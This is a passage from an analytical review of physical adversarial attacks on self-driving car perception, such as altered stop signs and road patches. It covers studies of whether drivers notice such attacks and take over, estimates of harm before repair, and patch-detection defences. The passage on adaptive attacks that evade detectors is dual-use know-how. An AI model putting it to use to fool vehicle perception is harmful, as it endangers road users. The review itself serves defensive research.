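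Neither study included a question about whether people had noticed an alteration. Someone who agrees that a picture shows a stop sign may have missed the alteration, or noticed it and still recognized the sign.

In both studies, Garcia and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the AI and may trust it too much. This conclusion assumes that the AI would misread every attacked sign. The 0% accuracy they cite came from earlier papers that tested particular research models rather than current cars, and the participants were asked only about "current AI technology". Standard detectors recognised RP2's original stop signs well. In the tests described earlier, production cars recognised the altered stop sign in 10 of 12 combinations of car and attack pattern. A person who expects a car to recognise such a sign may therefore be right about most cars.

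The ratings show that a visible alteration does little to make people doubt the car. This is harmless if the car resists the attack, but if it does not, the driver has no advance warning. Drivers cannot tell from the driver's seat whether their car would resist.

### Dirty roads and ice

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, asked 100 American car owners to rate pictures of a stop sign and a road, each shown clean and altered by an attack. The altered stop sign had a ShapeShifter pattern, and the altered road had the Dirty Road Patch. Participants were not told about the attacks.

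People distinguished the clean scenes from the altered ones, and they generally expected the AI to do worse than a human driver. The exception was the patched road, where they thought the AI would detect the lane lines about as well as they could see them. This comparison is slightly unfair because participants judged whether the picture showed the lines "clearly" to them but whether the AI would "detect" them, and a line can be detectable without being clear. The wording cannot explain the whole result, because participants were also more confident that the AI would drive safely on the patched road than at the altered stop sign.

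Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long, and was told to imagine being in the car and supervising it. In the road video, which 43 people saw, the car swerved across the road and hit an oncoming truck. Of these viewers, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the patch was ice or water. On average, viewers did not believe that anyone had caused the crash on purpose.

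A driver can take over without suspecting an attack. Someone who believes there is ice ahead, for example, may well grip the wheel. But the wrong explanation can affect how drivers respond. If they expect ice, they may prepare for a skid and avoid sharp steering when they need to counter a steering command from the car.

The other 57 people saw a car overshoot an altered stop sign. Of these, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and only 13 wrote that the AI had failed to stop or that a human had intervened, so some answers must have included both. Three people mentioned that something was wrong with the sign. Although one of the questions referred to a "STOP sign violation", 25 people gave answers suggesting that they did not understand why a driver would need to take over.

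Most of this group therefore missed both the car's mistake and its cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers overshoot stop signs so often that participants saw nothing unusual. The sign's size and angle in the video may also have hidden the pattern.

Only the road video ended in a collision, so comparing the two videos is not a fair test of which attack people notice more easily. The crash probably explains much of why people who saw the road video were less satisfied with the car and more willing to take over. The pictures of the road also differed in ways other than the patch, such as the size of the truck. People who watched the crash before saying they would take over also had information that a real driver would not have had in time.

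### Noticing the sign and still not stopping

Driving simulators allow researchers to compare what people notice with what they do. Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, tested 20 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. The drivers knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about security. Each completed four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each.

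In one drive, the car did not recognise a stop sign with stickers modelled on RP2's. After the drive, participants chose from a list of unusual events that they might have seen:

| Did the driver report the change to the sign? | Stopped | Did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 8 |
| No | 3 | 2 |

Fewer than half of the drivers who reported the alteration stopped the car, while three of the five who did not report it stopped. With so few people, the two rates could easily be the same, but the results do show that noticing an altered sign is neither necessary nor sufficient for a driver to stop. Aliebrahimi suggests that the three drivers who stopped without noticing the stickers had realised the car was not going to stop.

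The 15 out of 20 figure probably overstates how many people noticed the stickers. The list offered three events, including a "physical change of stop sign", and the option "not sure". If everyone who missed the change had guessed among the three events, 75% would have answered correctly even if only 62.5% had noticed it. Participants may also have become more watchful during the session, because every drive contained an attack and was followed by questions about it.

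The other three attacks help explain why people act, although none involved altering an object to fool a perception model. When traffic lights changed between red and green every two seconds, 19 of the 20 drivers noticed and 13 of those stopped. When the instrument panel repeatedly went dark, 19 noticed and nobody stopped. Aliebrahimi attributes the difference to whether drivers could foresee a dangerous result. Most drivers know the danger of faulty lights at a junction, but few know that stickers can fool a car's perception model.

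### Three stop signs in virtual reality

The most detailed study of how drivers react to altered signs is *Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used a virtual-reality system of the same name to record where people looked and when they took control. Participants wore a headset with an eye tracker and sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 30 mph through three junctions. They used hand controllers instead of a steering wheel, and there were no other cars or pedestrians. The researchers advertised the study as a test of how easy the system was to use.

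The first junction had a clean stop sign, the second a dirty one and the last an attacked one. The car stopped by itself at the clean and dirty signs but not at the attacked one. The study used eight attacked signs in all: two made with the one-step digital method, three with shadows, and one each with RP2, projected light (the SLAP attack) and the hiding attack by Jia and colleagues.

Participants reacted more strongly to the attacked sign on all three measures:

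| Measure | Dirty sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of fixations | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Abnormality, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Takeover measure | 0.16 | 0.69 |

People tended to have longer fixations, periods when the eyes rest on one place, on signs they later rated as more abnormal (correlation 0.56). The dirty sign is a useful control because it shows that people did not respond equally to all marks on a stop sign.

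### How many people took over

The paper also reports that 42% of participants took over at the attacked sign during this first run. The 0.69 in the table is a different measure and does not mean that 69% of drivers took over. Ma and colleagues describe the values behind the table as rescaled, and they define the takeover measure in two ways, as the share of people who took over and as when they did so relative to reaching the sign.

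Rescaling does not explain a second discrepancy. The takeover rates for individual attacks were all well above 42%:

| Attack | Participants who took over |
|---|---|
| Shadow | 81% |
| One-step digital method | 70% |
| Jia and colleagues | 58% |
| SLAP | 52% |

There is no rate for RP2. If the same number of people saw each of the eight signs, the overall rate would be about 62% even if nobody took over at the RP2 sign. That is close to the 64% recorded in a second run, after the researchers taught participants about attacks, so this table's rates may come from that run. The paper does not explain the difference.

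The reported number of participants also varies. The introduction gives 60, the description of the sample gives 89, and another passage gives 91 before the instruction and 89 after it. The takeover rates of 42% in the first run and 64% in the second are the most reliable figures in the study, because they match the counts of 37 and 57 people out of 89.

### Looking longer without acting more

People looked longest at the signs made with SLAP and the attack by Jia and colleagues, and rated them the most abnormal. Yet these signs had the lowest published takeover rates. Shadows attracted less attention but produced the most takeovers. One participant switched to manual control after seeing "a big black hole on a stop sign" and guessing that the sign was broken. Another noticed a fainter shadow and thought it was normal.

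The order could be due to chance. If the eight signs were shared equally, only about 11 people saw each one in each run. A rate of about 50% from 11 people has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. Still, the pattern is a reason not to measure gaze in place of action. A long look may mean that the driver suspects a problem, or only that the sign is bright or hard to make out.

Ma and colleagues also compared people's reactions with four measures of how much an attack had changed the picture. L1 and L2 are the pixel distances described earlier. Average structural similarity (ASS) works like SSIM. Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) tries to account for how visible each change is. The correlations were:

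| Image measure | Length of fixations | Rated abnormality | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| L2 | 0.36 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| ASS | 0.14 | −0.54 | 0.13 |
| PSD | 0.29 | −0.36 | −0.02 |

None of the four measures predicts all three reactions. For example, signs with larger changes as measured by L2 held people's gaze longer, but people rated them as less abnormal and took over slightly less often. L1, L2 and PSD all correlate negatively with abnormality ratings, though one would expect larger changes to look more abnormal.

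These correlations may be due to chance. Ten of the twelve values are possible for a rank correlation over exactly seven items, so the researchers probably calculated them from seven signs. With seven items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these comes close. Seven signs are too few to show that the usual image measures fail to capture what drivers perceive, as the paper concludes, though that may well be true.

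### What the order of the signs did

Ma and colleagues always put the attacked sign last. In a pilot study they had put it second, and participants were so surprised when the car didn't stop that they became more cautious at the dirty sign that followed. Moving the attack to the end kept it from affecting the results for the dirty sign, but every participant then reached the attack after watching the car stop correctly twice. This may have lowered the takeover rate by building trust, although practice with the controls may have raised it.

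A larger problem is that the car ignored only the attacked sign. Participants rated the signs after the drive, so anyone who had seen the car run a stop sign had good reason to call that sign abnormal, whatever it looked like. To separate the effect of the sign's appearance from that of the car's behaviour, researchers would also need to test a dirty sign that the car ignores and an attacked sign at which it stops.

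The car's behaviour probably had less influence on takeovers before the sign. The simulated car braked at 10 m/s², about as hard as a real car can, so it could start braking for a clean sign as late as nine metres away, or 0.7 seconds at 30 mph. If it did brake that late, drivers had almost no time to notice that it wasn't braking for the attacked sign and react. Those who took over earlier must have responded to something else, such as the pattern on the sign, the presence of a stop sign or a general distrust of the car. One participant took over at every junction and said they could never fully trust an automated vehicle.

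Another pilot study supports the idea that some takeovers had nothing to do with the attack. Many participants had trouble seeing the pattern, and often started braking when they saw a red stop sign in the distance, paying little attention to its surface as they got closer. The researchers then made the scene brighter and cut the speed from 45 to 30 mph. These changes made the patterns easier to study, but they also mean that the main results come from fairly good viewing conditions.

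The researchers present the scenario as Level 3, but the participants were probably more attentive than many Level 3 drivers, because they had nothing else to do. Even so, 52 of the 89 did not take over in the first run.

### Teaching drivers about attacks

After the first run, Ma and colleagues explained to participants what adversarial attacks are, what an attacker might want and how the attacks could affect automated cars. They also showed examples of altered stop signs. The participants then repeated the drive.

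| Result at the attacked sign | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Took over | 37 of 89 (42%) | 57 of 89 (64%) |
| Correctly reported the car's odd behaviour | 57 (64%) | 75 (84%) |

The improvement is large, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the instruction, because no control group repeated the drive without being taught anything. The participants already knew the route, and the car failed at the third junction in both runs. Drivers who had seen it run that stop sign a few minutes earlier could have been ready the second time without a lesson on adversarial examples.

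The questions between the two runs gave participants further hints. The researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual about the stop signs and whether the car had behaved strangely at any junction. They then showed participants pictures of the attacked signs and asked which one they had seen at the third junction. Some participants also saw a different attacked sign in the second run, so part of the change may be because some signs were easier to spot than others.

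The counts of correct reports also have problems. Before the instruction, 24 people named the wrong junction, which suggests that some of the correct answers were guesses too. For the period after the instruction, the paper lists 75 correct reports and five missing or wrong ones, but does not account for the other nine of the 89 participants.

In a better test, one group of drivers would learn about attacks, another would take an unrelated lesson of the same length, and the attacked sign would vary. Counting takeovers at harmless signs too would help show whether drivers who learned about attacks had become better at recognizing them or just more cautious in general.

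In the second run, 32 of the 89 participants still did not take over, even though they had just learned about the attack and were driving towards a junction where the car had already failed. This may be the most informative result. Drivers who had heard about such attacks once, months earlier, would probably do worse.

### Warnings from a car that does not know it is wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked participants what information would help a driver take over safely. Of the 43 people who saw the road video, 34 wanted an alert, 20 wanted the car to explain its decisions and 18 wanted it to explain its errors. One participant suggested a chime and a message that the car "cannot detect part of the road ahead".

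A perception error made with high confidence would not trigger an alert, so more alerts would help only if a separate system could detect the error.

A more promising suggestion came from the 57 people who saw the stop-sign video, 20 of whom wanted the car to point out the stop sign. One proposed a dashboard message such as "stop sign approaching", so that drivers would know that the AI had detected it. Drivers who saw a stop sign but no message could then tell that the AI had missed it, even if the car did not recognise its own mistake.

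*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested displays of this kind with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. It studied "silent failures", in which the car misses a hazard or plans a path into it and gives no warning. The study did not involve attacks, but a successful hiding attack causes the same kind of failure. One display drew coloured boxes around every object the car had detected in the driver's view of the road. Another drew the car's planned path, a third showed both, and a comparison group had neither. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, or the planned path ran into the hazard.

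The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers largely by making drivers more aware. Higher trust may not be a benefit here, since people who trust a car more may check it less.

Drivers would need different displays to notice different attacks. Boxes around detected objects could reveal a hiding attack, because a visible object would have no box, or an appearing attack, because a box would surround nothing. They would help little against the Dirty Road Patch, which bends the car's planned path without hiding an object. A display of that path could show the error before the car starts to drift. It would also help with a model such as LeapVAD, whose output sometimes included both a pedestrian and a recommendation to keep driving. In that case, the box would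 be in the right place and only the planned path would look wrong.

Drivers still have to notice a missing box while the car is moving, which may be hard when the display shows many boxes. Wang and colleagues chose drivers aged 23 to 42 who were familiar with driver assistance and had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year. Other drivers may find the displays harder to use.

In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a Level 3 driving simulator to vary the type of attack and gave only some participants explanations from the car. Their preliminary results suggest that explanations help more with some attacks than with others, although the published summary gives no figures. This fits the differences between a missing sign and a bent path.

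### When nobody is driving

All these studies put a person in the driver's seat and gave them a way to take control. Passengers in a Level 4 car may be reading, asleep or facing away from the road, and the car may be empty. A passenger who sees an altered stop sign and realises that the car is not slowing can at most ask it to stop, if it offers a way to do so. At 30 mph, the car travels 40 metres if three seconds pass between the passenger starting the request and the car starting to brake.

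Training drivers and improving dashboard displays do little to protect a driverless car. A remote assistant could in principle look for missing bounding boxes, but would have to watch the car continuously, not just when it sends a help request. An assistant watching many cars would have less time for each than a driver has for one.

Passengers' reactions also matter because people who feel unsafe may stop using the service. Alam, Bryans and colleagues, in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave 50 people simulated robotaxi rides along a five-mile city route. Each person took a normal ride, one with a passive cyberattack and one with an active cyberattack. Passengers trusted the service less after the passive attack. The active attack had a stronger effect, making them feel less safe and see more risk. These ratings measure how people judge a ride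 after something has gone wrong, but they do not show whether a passenger would have spotted an altered sign beforehand or could have done anything about it.

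## Reporting and removing an artefact, and what that does to the threat

A driver who takes over protects only their own car. The artefact stays in place, and the next susceptible car may have a less attentive driver or none at all. Later cars are protected only if the artefact is removed, which means someone has to report it or find it during an inspection, and someone with authority over the sign or road has to repair it.

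### How a defaced sign gets repaired

Road crews in the United States already have guidance that covers many attacks on signs. ITE, a professional body for transport engineers, lists stickers and paint as vandalism and recommends evaluating any defaced sign for prompt replacement. It advises closer monitoring and faster repairs for stop and yield signs. The Texas transport department, TxDOT, asks for repairs to regulatory and warning signs "as soon as possible" and requires every employee to report damage. Signs that only give directions can wait longer. An older guide, *Maintenance of Signs and Sign Supports for Local Roads and Streets*, generally allows two weeks for non-critical signs.

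Agencies also check signs without waiting for complaints, and NCHRP, a US highway research programme, advises them to inspect stop signs on a regular schedule. But some of the methods that ITE lists would never reveal an attack, because nobody looks at the altered sign. An agency may replace signs when they reach their expected age, or judge a whole group by the condition of a few control signs. A night-time inspection is more likely to reveal an attack. The federal highway agency, FHWA, says spray paint can reduce how well a sign reflects headlights, which is hard to judge by eye in daylight. A sticker made of ordinary printed material might also show up at night as a dark shape.

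Repairs can be quick once a report arrives. New York City's Department of Transportation took an average of 1.5 business days to repair priority regulatory signs in the 2025 fiscal year, against a target of three, and 1.6 in the first four months of fiscal 2026. Allowing for weekends, 1.5 business days is about 2.1 calendar days. The department measures repair time from notification, so these averages exclude the time before the damage was reported.

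Cars can also send reports. In a pilot project in Ohio, vehicles with cameras and lidar checked about 3,000 miles of road for defects. University of Cincinnati's *AI technology could change how potholes are repaired in Ohio* (2026) gives Honda's accuracy figures as 99% for damaged or obstructed signs, 93% for damaged guardrails and 89% for potholes. Smart Cities Dive reported that state employees drove the vehicles and that operators compared the results with the agency's visual inspections.

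The project did not test adversarial artefacts, and its 99% accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. If one sign in a hundred were damaged, a system that labelled every sign undamaged would also be 99% accurate. Still, detecting damage is easier than detecting attacks, because the software does not have to distinguish a computed pattern from ordinary graffiti when both need cleaning off. A driverless fleet could send the same kind of report, provided its cameras flagged the damage even when its perception model misread the sign.

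### What maintenance records cannot show

A crew that peels a computed pattern off a stop sign will probably record it as vandalism. Maintenance records could therefore contain attacks that nobody recognised, and a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that none had happened. The survey by Chi and colleagues reviews published research, so it also can't show how often anyone has attacked cars on public roads, only what researchers have managed to do.

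The experiments with people also didn't measure how long an artefact would have stayed up before someone removed it. Researchers could estimate this without attacking anything, by using dated street photographs to find when ordinary stickers appeared on signs and when they disappeared.

### Estimating the failures before removal

A simple estimate shows how much reporting could matter. Let $N$ be the number of vulnerable cars that pass each day, $s$ the system-level success rate and $c$ the share of failures that drivers correct. The expected number of uncorrected failures is

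$$F = N\, s\, (1-c)\, (T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{repair}}) ,$$

where the two times are the days until the first report and the days from that report to the repair.

If 200 vulnerable cars pass an artefact each day, the attack succeeds in 7% of drives, and drivers fail to correct 58% of the errors, there will be $200 \times 0.07 \times 0.58 \approx 8.1$ uncorrected errors a day. If the first report takes 0.4 days and the repair another three, about 28 uncorrected errors will occur before the repair is finished.

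If $V$ people pass the artefact each day and each reports it with probability $q$, the average wait for the first report is $1/(Vq)$ days. With 5,000 passers-by a day, the wait is 0.4 days if one in 2,000 reports it and four days if one in 20,000 does. This tenfold drop in reporting raises the total number of failures to about 57, rather than tenfold to 280, because the repair still takes three days. An artefact reported instantly would still cause about 24 failures before the crew arrived.

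In this estimate, a failure is an uncorrected error, such as driving through a stop line. Most such errors would not end in a crash.

### What nobody knows about the inputs

Repair time is the only input with a good published figure, and that figure comes from one city. The number of vulnerable cars is unknown because carmakers don't publish their perception software, and a pattern may fool only one model of car.

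The 7% in the example is close to the share of combinations that fooled production cars, but those tests measured what the dashboard showed at 5 mph. The 58% matches the share of people who did not take over in the first virtual-reality run, where the car had a driver with nothing else to do. For a driverless car, the 58% would become 100% unless a passenger or remote assistant stepped in. The chance that a passer-by reports a strange sign is a guess.

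These gaps make the estimate useless as a forecast. It would give four failures at a success rate of 1% and 79 at a rate of 20%. The estimate is more useful for comparisons in which the uncertain inputs stay the same, because they cancel out.

Disguising an artefact may also change the other inputs. A less conspicuous artefact might prompt fewer takeovers, and if drivers then failed to correct 80% of errors, the 57 failures would become 78. But disguise usually weakens an attack. If making the artefact ten times less likely to be reported also halved its success rate, the total would fall from 57 back to 28, and the attacker would have gained nothing. A loss of this size is plausible, because the AdvRoad posters, which imitate asphalt, lost roughly a third to a half of their success compared with a garish pattern.

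### When being noticed makes a difference

The table applies the same 8.1 failures a day to other situations. The last two columns show what happens when reports become ten times rarer.

| Situation | Days to first report | Days to repair | Failures | Failures with rarer reports | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 3 | 28 | 57 | 2.1 times |
| New York's average repair time | 0.4 | 2.1 | 20 | 50 | 2.4 times |
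| Repair within about five hours | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 34 | 7 times |
| Repair after two weeks | 0.4 | 14 | 117 | 146 | 1.25 times |
| Artefact that people seldom report | 10 | 3 | 106 | 836 | 7.9 times |
| Attack that ends after one hour | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

How conspicuous an artefact is matters most when it goes unreported for most of the time it is up. This happens when repairs are quick or when an artefact could stay up for months. The estimate of 836 failures holds only if the artefact still works after 103 days of weather, and a paper sticker might not.

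How noticeable an artefact is matters little when repairs are slow, because the artefact stays up long after the first complaint. It also does little to shorten an attack that the attacker ends, such as an hour-long projection. An attack on one particular car may need to work only once, in which case a complaint the next morning is too late. In these cases, the artefact's appearance can still affect whether a driver takes over or whether a witness remembers who was there.

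Regular inspections limit what an attacker gains when an artefact goes unreported. If a crew passes the sign once a week and always recognises the problem, the average wait in the example with rarer reports falls from four days to 2.1, and the total number of failures from 57 to about 42. With the more conspicuous artefact, the same inspections prevent fewer than one failure, because somebody usually reports it first.

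Reporting and removal do not work well against vehicle camouflage, because the vehicle moves, its owner may be entitled to keep the camouflage, and people who see it once may never see it again.

### Software that looks for patches

Automated detection could shorten the wait for a report or warn a car before it acts. Naturalistic patches, which imitate ordinary pictures, are the hardest to detect. To address this, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, retrained an object detector to recognise only adversarial patches. Their dataset contains 9,266 images and 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic.

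Each training image $x$ also appears in a sharpened version,

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x .$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 x$ measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and its four neighbours have 100, the Laplacian is $400 - 480 = -80$, and subtracting it from the pixel gives a sharpened brightness of 200. Sharpening exaggerates fine detail everywhere, so the patch and its surroundings look more alike. The network learns to find the patch in both the original and sharpened images and to produce similar internal features for them. This is meant to make it respond to what is adversarial about the pattern, even when the picture looks ordinary. When the trained detector examines a new image, another step blurs regions rich in natural detail.

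NAPGuard reached an average precision of 91% on naturalistic patches, compared with about 53% for the same detector with ordinary training. Nearly all the gain came from the new training, since blurring alone added only about one percentage point. The underlying pictures came from image collections showing people and everyday scenes, and Wu and colleagues left real-world tests to later work.

A broader benchmark gave less encouraging results. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against patches that hide people from detectors. A defence finds a patch and covers or replaces its pixels before the detector runs on the repaired image. The table gives the average precision for detecting the people, so higher is better for the defender.

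| Defence | T-SEA, an undisguised patch | GNAP, a dog picture | DM-NAP, a dog picture from a newer generator | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 73.5% | 71.2% | – |
| SAC | 48.8% | 73.5% | 71.4% | 0.04 s |
| NAPGuard | 79.2% | 81.3% | 74.0% | 0.46 s |
| NutNet | 68.0% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 73.6% | 83.2% | 84.6% | About 30 s |

NAPGuard gained 43 points against the undisguised patch, T-SEA, but only eight against GNAP and three against DM-NAP, which are disguised as dog pictures. Part of the reason is that the disguise made the attack weaker, but it also made the remaining damage harder to undo. Clean images scored about 93% on average, so NAPGuard recovered roughly three-quarters of the loss from T-SEA, two-fifths of the loss from GNAP and an eighth of the loss from DM-NAP.

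Wu and colleagues think that naturalistic patches blend in because their fine detail resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and other patches. They think defences miss naturalistic patches because these differ too much from the examples in the training data. Retraining with more varied examples supports this explanation, as it raised NAPGuard's result against DM-NAP from 71% to 86%. Against two types of patch left out of the retraining, the result rose from about 51% to 72%, so unfamiliar patterns remained a problem.

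Zheng and colleagues found that the defences were also worse at locating small patches than large ones. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that pedestrians take up less of the frame in driving images than in INRIA, a collection of pictures of people used in many patch tests. A patch on a distant pedestrian may therefore be hard to find, although Cao and colleagues add that patches also tend to lose their effect when the pedestrian is small.

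Speed also limits what these programs can do inside a car. At 30 mph, a car travels about six metres while NAPGuard processes one image on the benchmark's hardware, and about 400 metres while PAD processes one. PAD would be better suited to checking stored photographs overnight, but many other defences outperformed it in tests with printed patches because it often mistook people for patches. Those tests used 540 phone camera frames, taken at distances of up to nine metres. Real conditions may be harder, since *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches combined with natural image noise degrade models further.

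Appearing attacks were easier to stop. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes tests of defenses against Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack, adapted to make detectors report a person. On the detector the attack targeted, NAPGuard cut the false person's average precision from 35% to 1%, and NutNet and PAD cut it to zero. The attack uses a garish pattern, so these results may not apply to DiffSign's street-art posters.

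Blacking out a patch in the image works poorly for road signs. A person with a patch on their shirt still has a visible head and legs afterwards, but a stop sign under a full-sized poster has almost nothing left. For signs, it makes more sense to use the detection as an alert than to trust the repaired image.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who has a copy of the defence can design a pattern to get past it. For a patch detector, the attacker adds a term to the loss that penalises the detector's confidence that it has found a patch. Zheng and colleagues attacked NAPGuard this way. Such adaptive attacks substantially bypassed many of the defences. Among those that detect or outline patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected.

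PAD's result deserves some caution because a better attack might do more damage. PAD relies on a large image-segmentation model, and the attackers could not trace gradients through it, so they attacked indirectly, by constraining the patch to match its surroundings.

Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that patches seem to need, such as unusually strong internal activations or a high density of detail. They are harder to evade because a patch that suppresses these properties loses much of its effect. But they were weak to begin with, raising the average detection score from 31% to only 57% and 59%, compared with 76% for NAPGuard.

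A carmaker could keep its patch detector secret, so attackers would have to design a patch to evade a similar detector and rely on it evading the carmaker's too. An adaptive attack would then be less certain to work, but still possible.

### Maps, earlier drives and human reviewers

A car can also look for the effects of an attack without examining the pattern. If the map contains a stop sign and the camera detects none, something is wrong, whether the cause is a sticker, a branch or a parked lorry. Earlier drives can also show that a sign should be there. If cars missed a particular sign on 1% of ordinary passes, and the passes were independent, two misses in a row would occur in about one in 10,000 pairs of passes. Passes are often not independent, since a parked lorry can block the view for hours, but a blocked stop sign is also worth reporting.

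This comparison is harder to evade than a patch detector, because any successful hiding attack on a mapped sign creates a mismatch with the map. It works less well for appearing attacks. A stop sign missing from the map may be an attack or a genuine sign that a road crew put up that morning, and ignoring a genuine sign could be dangerous. Maps cannot help with a camouflaged van or a pedestrian in a patterned shirt, since neither has a fixed place.

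Alerting a human reviewer only when both kinds of check are triggered would reduce false alarms. If a patch detector flagged 5% of harmless signs and cars independently missed 1% of mapped signs for ordinary reasons, both would happen on about 0.05% of passes. In 100,000 passes, the reviewer would receive about 50 false alerts, compared with 5,000 from the patch detector alone. Dirt could trigger both checks and raise that number, but those alerts would still identify signs that need cleaning.

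A confirmed alert could also protect cars before the repair. A fleet operator could mark the stop sign as verified on its map, so that its cars stop there regardless of what their cameras detect. If this took half a day from the first report instead of three days, the 28 failures in the original example would fall to about seven, provided all the vulnerable cars belonged to that fleet. The operator would have to trust the map over the camera at that spot, and somebody would need to remove the instruction if the road layout changed.

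Li, Dai and Xiong propose a framework for human-AI collaboration that would involve people more directly, but it was still an aim when they published their first simulator tests. They tested two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, against three attacks designed to hide objects from them. None of the attacks had a high success rate in moving tests that included system-level features, but the results varied with location. Some detections failed at distances where a human driver would expect to brake. Reviewers with limited time could therefore start with the places where the car's perception is weakest and the distances at which people expect it to react.
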